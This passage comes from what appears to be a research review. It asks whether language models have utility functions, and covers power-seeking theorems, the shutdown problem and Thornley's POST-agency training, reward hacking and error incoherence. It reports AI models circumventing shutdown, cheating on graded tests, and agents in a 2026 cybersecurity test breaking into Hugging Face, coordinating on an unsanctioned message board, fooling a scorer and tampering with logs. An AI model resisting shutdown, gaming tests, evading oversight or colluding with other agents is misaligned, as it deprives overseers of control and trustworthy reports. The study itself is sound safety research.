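Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses the same internal direction for different characters. They wrote a harmless version of each of 500 harmful requests, then read the direction while the model processed an answer to each version. For the Assistant, the readings were on average 4.52 higher for the harmless answers. When the prompt gave the model an evil persona, they were 1.15 higher for the harmful answers.

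The wording of the conversation might have caused this reversal. To check, the researchers trained a similar predictor on a separate model that represents the meaning of texts but does not play a persona. This predictor's scores favoured harmless answers in both cases, which suggests that Gemma's direction tracks what the current character favours, not just whether a text is harmful.

The direction also predicted the preferences of characters that were not in its training data. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the direction's readings while the model played the evil persona correlated at 0.24 with that persona's utilities. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation, but a direction that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have given a negative correlation.

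Steering worked much better than prediction. Across six personas, steering along the Assistant's direction changed how often the model chose a task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. With open-ended prompts, the same steering seemed to make the evil persona more evil, but it had no such effect on the Assistant.

Steering could also make the model choose a task that its persona prompt counted against, which makes it less likely that the direction represents obedience to that prompt. A better reason for caution is that most of the personas came from prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, a predictor trained on the sadist was essentially useless for predicting the Assistant's preferences, and vice versa. Models may represent value separately for personas that come from training, or larger models may share less between characters.

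### Locating the utility function

To attribute a utility function to the model's parameters, we would need preferences that persist whichever character the model plays. Researchers could look for them by having a model imitate politicians whose voting records are known. If its imitations of both conservatives and progressives favoured a carbon tax more than the real politicians do, the shared error might come from a preference of the underlying model. It could also come from biased descriptions of politicians in the training data, so researchers would need to find the same lean in invented characters too. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference that influenced all the personas and found no clear evidence of one.

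Preferences that belong to a persona should stay the same across wordings and topics as long as the persona does, and should change when the persona changes. They might carry over to another model trained to play the same persona. The evidence currently fits best with preferences belonging to the persona, since they shift with it while the model reuses some of the machinery that represents them. But the Assistant's answers depend on wording and on irrelevant options, so a rough ranking is easier to attribute to it than a precise utility function.

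For a deployed agent, the test is to keep the model and the persona fixed and change the instructions, tools, memory or safeguards. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this with instructions. In a medical application, its method infers from a model's decisions how heavily the model penalises a missed case, a false alarm or a deferral. The researchers then prompt the model with different penalties and measure how far the inferred penalties move. They also separately vary the probabilities given to the model, so they can distinguish a change in apparent preferences from a change in beliefs.

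Safeguards can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If we fitted a utility function to the security tasks each product completes, Fable would probably seem to dislike some tasks that Mythos completes, much as the agent with no working email tool seemed to value privacy.

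## Does the case for power-seeking depend on utility maximisation?

A weaker form of the case does not depend on utility maximisation. A system that can carry out whatever task it is prompted to do will tend to acquire the money, access or information that the task requires. The stronger claim, that a system would take serious risks to gain power that no task requires, depends on the system being much closer to an expected utility maximiser. Even a perfect maximiser would harm people only if it had the wrong goals.

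### The argument step by step

Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would want many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of shared means includes survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and later writers group most of these together as power. We can set out the argument as follows:

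1. Advanced AI systems will have final goals, which they value for their own sake, and will choose actions that serve them.
2. These goals could be almost anything, because intelligence does not favour particular goals and developers cannot reliably choose them.
3. More power would make most final goals easier to achieve.
4. The systems will therefore pursue power.
5. They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, people will permanently lose control of their future.

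Utility maximisation enters in premise 1, as the usual account of what it means to choose actions that serve a goal, and the step from 3 to 4 depends on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare matters too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that being a billionaire would be useful but may not be worth the time and the risk of failure. An expected utility maximiser weighs all these considerations by their effect on expected utility, so if we knew its utilities and the odds, we could work out when it would pursue power. Coherence arguments are the usual reason to expect an agent to be such a maximiser, but AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply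 about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that they show only a pressure of unknown strength towards becoming one.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises an earlier problem with Bostrom's argument: it relies on an account of what it takes to promote a goal.

Premise 5 depends on what the AI's goals are. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to support the premise. The system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that achieving more of it outweighs that harm. A maximiser whose utility rises without limit with the number of paperclips fits the second description, but the definition of a maximiser doesn't require such a utility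 function.

### Counting final states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The left door leads to one final state, and the right door leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward over time, so only the final state's reward matters. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The optimal policy therefore goes right for three-quarters of reward functions. If the left state is being switched off, those reward functions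 favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define a position's power as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged across reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 in the hall, because the highest of three draws averages 3/4.

The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't independent. Suppose we assign any four different rewards to the four final states. Of the 24 ways to do this, 6 put the highest reward on the left and 18 put it on the right. "Most reward functions" in the theorem means that, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour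 staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's score.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they do not prove it. They also acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards and don't pick them blindly.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we divide up the final states. He imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If the left door led to nine such states, the optimal policy would go left three times in four. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would see all nine states as much the same than that we could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. If so, we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states unless we know which differences it cares about.

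### Why counting texts gives no such result

The result no longer holds if utility can depend on everything the agent does. Suppose that after going through either door, the agent presses one of three buttons. Behind the right door, each button leads to a different final state, while behind the left door the buttons do nothing. There are still four final states, but six histories of actions, three for each door. If we draw a utility for each history independently, each door is best half the time. An agent behind the left door can't affect its final state, but it can still choose which button to press, and a utility function over histories can assign different values to those choices.

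A token-level reward is of this kind, since it can depend on the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50 tokens left to write after the next one, every choice of next token leaves $100{,}000^{50}$ possible continuations. If utilities were assigned to these texts at random, each token would be equally likely to be optimal. The exception is the token that ends the text, which leaves only one continuation, so the optimal text would tend to be long. Losing access to a bank account doesn't reduce the number of texts a model can write. The fact that every policy is optimal for some token-level reward therefore gives us no reason to expect power-seeking.

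Convergence can return if the model values only results in the world, such as whether a company makes a profit, because access to the bank account then affects which results it can bring about. But the existence of a reward function that fits the model's behaviour is not enough evidence that it values only results.

### A theorem without optimal agents

Real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a similar result for any system whose behaviour we can redirect by changing a setting $\theta$, which might be a reward function, a utility function or just a number. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the system brings about an outcome in the set $A$. The system is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there are $n$ ways of reshuffling the setting, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, such that

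$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ f(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)\quad\text{for every } i$$

and the new settings are all different. Among all the reshuffled versions of any setting, at least $n$ times as many then favour $B$ as favour $A$.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, an apple or a cherry, and the setting assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes Pac-Man choose a fruit, so $n$ is 2. Pac-Man chooses the ghost under two of the six possible assignments and a fruit under the other four. The theorem also covers a system with no utilities, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It does not cover a system that runs into the ghost whatever the setting.

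A prompt can be such a setting. Suppose an office agent can tidy a folder with the access it already has, but needs an administrator's password to update the website, pay an invoice or book a venue. It completes the task named in its prompt 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does one of the other three at random. It therefore obtains the password 20 per cent of the time when asked to tidy the folder, and about 93 per cent of the time when asked to do any of the other tasks. Swapping "tidy the folder" with each of the other tasks meets the condition with $n=3$, so the prompts that make the agent more likely than not to get the password outnumber the rest three to one. This result doesn't require the agent to have a utility function, or even to behave consistently from one conversation to the next.

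Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable systems. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. An algorithm too weak to find its way out of the first room will stay there whatever rewards we set. One that explores well may stay in the first room if a key there has a higher reward than a sword elsewhere, but leave if we swap the two rewards.

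The theorem counts settings without weighting them by how often each one occurs. If nearly all users want tidy folders, the office agent will rarely get the password. If its developers train it never to ask for passwords, the condition no longer holds.

The theorem also does not show which goals training puts into a model. To apply it to training, we treat the reward function as the setting and the trained policy's behaviour as the outcome. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, but they call this speculation. Even if they are right, the rewards developers choose may not resemble the reshuffled ones.

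Thorstad supports this last point by comparing the model to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We could reshuffle this person's values to favour robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to have turned out a criminal. This is a good reason not to treat the counts as probabilities, but it doesn't show that training reliably produces good values. Thorstad defends that claim partly by appealing to the moral understanding of language models. When GPT-4o was told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. That answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task with real tools.

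### How much follows if goals are random?

Gallow and Tarsney both grant that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about its goals, but they reach different conclusions about power.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random utility to every way the world might go, including what Sia does. For any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third is a coin toss between two further worlds. If utilities follow a normal distribution, the coin toss is best about 30 per cent of the time and each of the other acts about 35 per cent. The expected utility of the toss is the average of two utilities, so it is less often extremely high or low.

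Sia is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. If she can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, she will let the first one pass four times in five. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette.

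Gallow finds a third bias, towards an agent keeping its current desires, since with new desires it might choose things it now ranks lower. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require this, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to it. That may be right, but an agent that cares about the future could still foresee losing a goal and try to prevent it.

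Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. One reply is that comparing acts two at a time hides how many plans share a first step. If eight of ten possible plans begin with earning money, and each plan is equally likely to be best, the agent will earn money 80 per cent of the time, even though any two plans are evenly matched. Gallow's example of the prizes works the same way. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether most plans in real decisions begin by gathering resources, and Gallow makes no general assumption about which decisions Sia will face. If someone objects instead to the random desires, Gallow asks which other distribution they would use.

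Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what he calls a grain of truth in the thesis. He assigns random utilities to final outcomes only. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every outcome and every lottery over outcomes that it could in the other, plus some it could not. Tarsney proves that an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation. It is almost certain to do so if the extra options extend the range in every direction, because it can then always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, since a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without it.

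Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one such an agent will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth values these situations at 1 and 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome values them at 1/3 and 1/2. So we can't say which situation offers more power without knowing something about the agent's tastes.

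The problem largely disappears if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the agent does nothing, all four are equally likely, so its expected utility is 0.5. A bid for absolute power yields the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails, so the agent will make the bid if its chance of success is above 1/2. If doing nothing had an expected utility of 0.7, the chance would have to be above 5/6. An agent may therefore not seek power if it already expects a good outcome or if strong rivals make success unlikely.

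Tarsney does not claim that this power must come at anyone's expense. For example, if a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. He also considers agents that dislike seeking power as such. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. But we know something about language models, because their developers train them towards particular values.

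### Three grades of premise

Full expected utility maximisation supports the strongest predictions. We can calculate what risks a system would run for power, as in Tarsney's case, only if it has one cardinal utility function and applies it to every gamble. Such a system would also have the same goals from one task to the next, so power it gained in one task would still be useful in another. There is little evidence that current language models are like this, since the strength of their preferences changes with the wording of a question and the presence of options that nobody should pick.

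A system could want power even if it has stable preferences over only some outcomes. If it reliably wants a certain charity to survive, it has a reason to protect the charity's budget, even if it can't compare a kayak with a horse. A commenter on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, an online discussion of von Neumann–Morgenstern agents, argues that caring about the future is enough for instrumental convergence unless other concerns override it. The commenter applies this to language models whose training gives them a preference for staying helpful and honest. If a system has such a preference, we can expect it to protect and gather useful means when doing so requires little sacrifice and breaks none of its other commitments, but we can't say how much it would sacrifice for them. Ranking outcomes in a questionnaire isn't enough to show that a system has such a preference, since some models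 ranked outcomes but wrote no better essays for their favourites.

Competence at pursuing goals given in a prompt is enough to support the conclusion, drawn from the office agent, that many tasks will lead a capable system to acquire access or resources. Someone who wants power can also use such a system to get it. But this competence gives no reason to expect the agent to keep the password for its own purposes after the task is over. A prompt can, however, supply an ambitious goal. An agent told to maximise a company's profits over ten years would have most of the incentives of a utility maximiser while it followed the instruction, even if it had no lasting goals of its own.

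Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this competence does not yet lead reliably even to harmless kinds of power-seeking. By Tarsney's definition, free information never reduces an agent's power and often increases it. Yet the models that Everitt and colleagues tested on tower-building measured too little, whereas the agent in Arghal and colleagues' grids sometimes collected a useless key. Claude Mythos Preview's preference for tasks with more autonomy is closer to a desire for power, but it appeared in choices between tasks, not in attempts to gain more autonomy during a task.

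A more direct experiment could leave the administrator's password within reach of an office agent during many different tasks. If the agent took the password only when a task required it, competence at the task would explain the behaviour. If it also took the password during unrelated tasks, under different prompts and personas, that would be evidence of a stable preference for access. To support full utility maximisation, the agent would also have to accept more risk to get the password when it placed more value on what the password made possible, as measured by its other choices.

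## Do the shutdown problem and reward hacking depend on it?

Neither problem requires a full utility function. If an agent prefers to keep running in even one situation, it has a reason to interfere with its off switch in that situation. A model may exploit a flawed test simply because its training or its prompt favours whatever passes. But the shutdown problem gets harder as an agent's preferences become more complete, so gaps in those preferences could make an AI system safer.

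### When an agent cares about its off switch

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent does nothing, 10 per cent if it resists and 90 per cent if it invites a press, and that none of these options uses up any resources. The agent will resist if it prefers what happens when it keeps running to what happens when it shuts down, and will invite a press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend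 on which other options are available, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it wants better chances of getting what it prefers. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care how probability is divided between equally good outcomes, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. It does not assume Completeness, so it covers some agents that have no utility function.

Completeness matters because it gives the agent many preferences about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent looks up facts for its user and can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, since all the other long runs are better or worse than that one. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36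 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In at least 30 pairs it prefers one length to the other, and by the first theorem it will often act on that preference.

The third theorem shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes give up something now to influence the button. Suppose the agent prefers finding 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow to finding 6 today and 2 tomorrow, and prefers 6 and 2 to 7 and 0. If it likes 6 and 2 at least as much as finding 6 today and then shutting down, it must prefer 5 and 5 to shutting down after 6, so it will give up a fact today to stay on. If it likes 6 and 2 less, it must prefer shutting down after 6 to 7 and 0, so it will give up a fact today to shut down. Only an agent with a preferential gap between 6 and 2 and shutting down after 6 can avoid both conclusions.

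### Putting the gaps in the right place

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters before it shuts down. Such an agent prefers a short trajectory with 5 facts to a short trajectory with 4, but has no preference between either and any long trajectory.

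In practice an agent rarely knows when it will shut down, so it has to choose between lotteries. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend some effort resisting it.

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
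| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but one trained in Thornley's way allows it. Resisting would leave the second agent with one fewer paperclip whether it shuts down early or late, and would only make a late shutdown more likely, which it doesn't prefer to an early one. This follows from Thornley's condition on preferences and some further assumptions, mainly that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference among them. For instance, someone with no preference between ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.

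The agent can still make investments. For each length of time it might run before shutdown, it works out how good the result of each action would be, then adds up these values without weighting them by probability. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 later, and might shut down in between. Earning $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits, even if there is a 99 per cent chance that it will shut down first. During training, its developers can change how much each length counts, but the agent won't adjust when shutdown becomes more likely.

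A competent agent gives every possible length at least a tiny probability, whatever it does. The gaps therefore appear only in artificial choices between lengths that are certain. In all its real choices, the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. A researcher who tested it on realistic decisions could find a single formula, other than expected utility, that predicts them all.

### Results on language models

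Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried this training on language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their prompts describe a task and let the model choose when it will shut down and whether to do better or worse work. The model answers each prompt 32 times. The reward depends on the quality of the work but shrinks the more often the model has already chosen the same shutdown time, so the model gets the most reward by varying the shutdown time and always doing the better work.

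In April 2026 they reported that one fine-tuned model did this almost perfectly. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their results. If the researchers shuffle the options, a model that always picks the first one will seem to have no preference about length, so position bias can look like a preferential gap.

The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used bigger models, randomised the order and let the models reason briefly. It also tested whether the models would give up points to influence shutdown, which the training prompts had not involved. In one example, a legal summary will score 3 if the model shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late, and the chance of a late shutdown is 35 per cent. The model can raise that chance to 75 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent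 of Thornley's kind would decline. A second set of prompts offered smaller gains. The table shows how often models gave up points after training with an ordinary reward or with the new one.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
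| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training did more than make the models erratic. They still influenced shutdown at least 95 per cent of the time when this improved the work at one or both lengths and harmed it at neither, and random answers can't push a rate from 71 per cent to below 50. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to influence shutdown in most cases. The models were only choosing between described options, so the results don't show that they would leave a real off switch alone.

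### Is the proposal needed, and what would it cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people might take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous, or might dislike disobeying. It could then have complete preferences and still shut down.

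Thornley worries that we couldn't be confident we had trained an agent to dislike tampering strongly and generally enough. The proposal is meant as a backup for agents whose other values have gone wrong. Thorstad thinks an agent that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. How much we need the backup therefore depends on how badly training can fail, which the theorems don't address.

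Current evidence of resistance to shutdown does not settle this question. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. An unclear instruction to finish the task explains most of these results better than a lasting desire to survive does.

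Thorstad also argues that Thornley's agents would be less useful. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off not having paid his taxes. Such a person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar comparison by arguing that a taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas the agent has no preference between outcomes in which it is shut down at different times. This reply defends the agent's consistency but doesn't help its user. An agent monitoring a dam, for example, won't give up any of its other work to arrange a backup battery if running out of power counts as shutdown.

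One further objection is that an agent that resists shutdown and finds itself still running might conclude that it is powerful and can make many more paperclips. If it expects to make 10 paperclips with a late shutdown instead of 2, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed. Another objection is that the agent might build other agents that lack the gaps in its preferences. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, because building a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a new training process, which people would be more likely to notice.

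Thornley argued in the debate over money pumps that agents with incomplete preferences can also avoid sure losses. If so, there is little reason to treat completeness as a goal for AI design. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that safety requires incomplete preferences. A language model's lack of a single utility function is therefore not bad in itself, but it is not automatically good either, because only incomplete preferences about when the agent shuts down have this safety benefit. A model whose attitude to risk changes with the wording of the prompt could still reliably prefer to keep running.

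### Cheating without a goal

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

Training can produce this behaviour in a model that has no representation of its score. GRPO, the training method described earlier, makes every token in a high-scoring attempt more likely, so if the only attempts that pass the tests are cheats, the model becomes more likely to cheat.

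A prompt can also encourage cheating without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

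When agents working alone read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents who saw an empty team record without that sentence. This difference fits a goal of getting work accepted, since someone with that goal would respond to the sentence in the same way.

Other results fit such a goal badly. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, although an agent that wanted acceptance had little reason to copy rejected work. The tendency to cheat also hardly carried over outside the conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per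 cent. A habit that the agent picks up from its context explains this better than a stable goal does. Models also differ in how easily they pick up the habit. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks more like the pursuit of a goal. During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The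 METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that 700 joined the attack, and that their apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

These agents developed new methods, divided up the work and kept going for days when the scorer blocked them, whereas copying a teammate's code takes no planning. Attributing to them the goal of getting cheats past the scorer helps us predict this behaviour. But the goal may not have been stable. The score came from the test, the message board kept the project going, and the agents may have had no interest in the score or the project once the test ended. Not all of them took part, and *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* records one that called the activity malicious and refused. We should also be careful about inferring motives from what the agents wrote,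 since 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A goal that lasts only as long as a task can still lead to serious harm, as it did when the agents broke into another company's systems.

### Systematic and random errors

If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, we would expect it to fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this by splitting errors into two parts:

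$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues use error-incoherence to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. If a model's answers are evenly split between 10 and 14, bias and variance each contribute 4 to the average squared error, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

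They used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions and coding tasks, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, random error made up a larger share of their total error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones but more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

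Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, we would learn little about the most common failures from a utility function, and having several attempts check one another would help. Averaging o4-mini's answers reduced its variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

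The random share of a model's error can rise even as both random and systematic error fall. If bias squared falls from 4 to 0.5 while variance falls from 4 to 1.5, total error falls from 8 to 2, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The measure also depends on the grader. The coding tasks counted passing every test as correct, so a model that reliably passed the tests by cheating would have no measured error. A model that always tried to cheat but failed in different ways could seem incoherent even though its aim never changed.

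There is also reason to expect the random part of the error to shrink. Training on outcomes rewards whatever reaches the result, so it should reduce any variation that makes a model fail. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser and found that bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, but those models learned by predicting each step and were never rewarded for the final result. They also worry about tasks where the training objective differs from what developers intended. As models become more capable, both variance and failures to follow the training objective may fall towards zero. Most of the remaining error would then be consistent and come from the flawed objective.

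Groups of agents might also become more consistent than their members. If one agent reports on a shared message board that a method failed, the others can drop it, which corrects errors somewhat as averaging does. This may be one reason OpenAI's agents could keep working on the scorer for days, even if any one of them would have lost track of the task alone.
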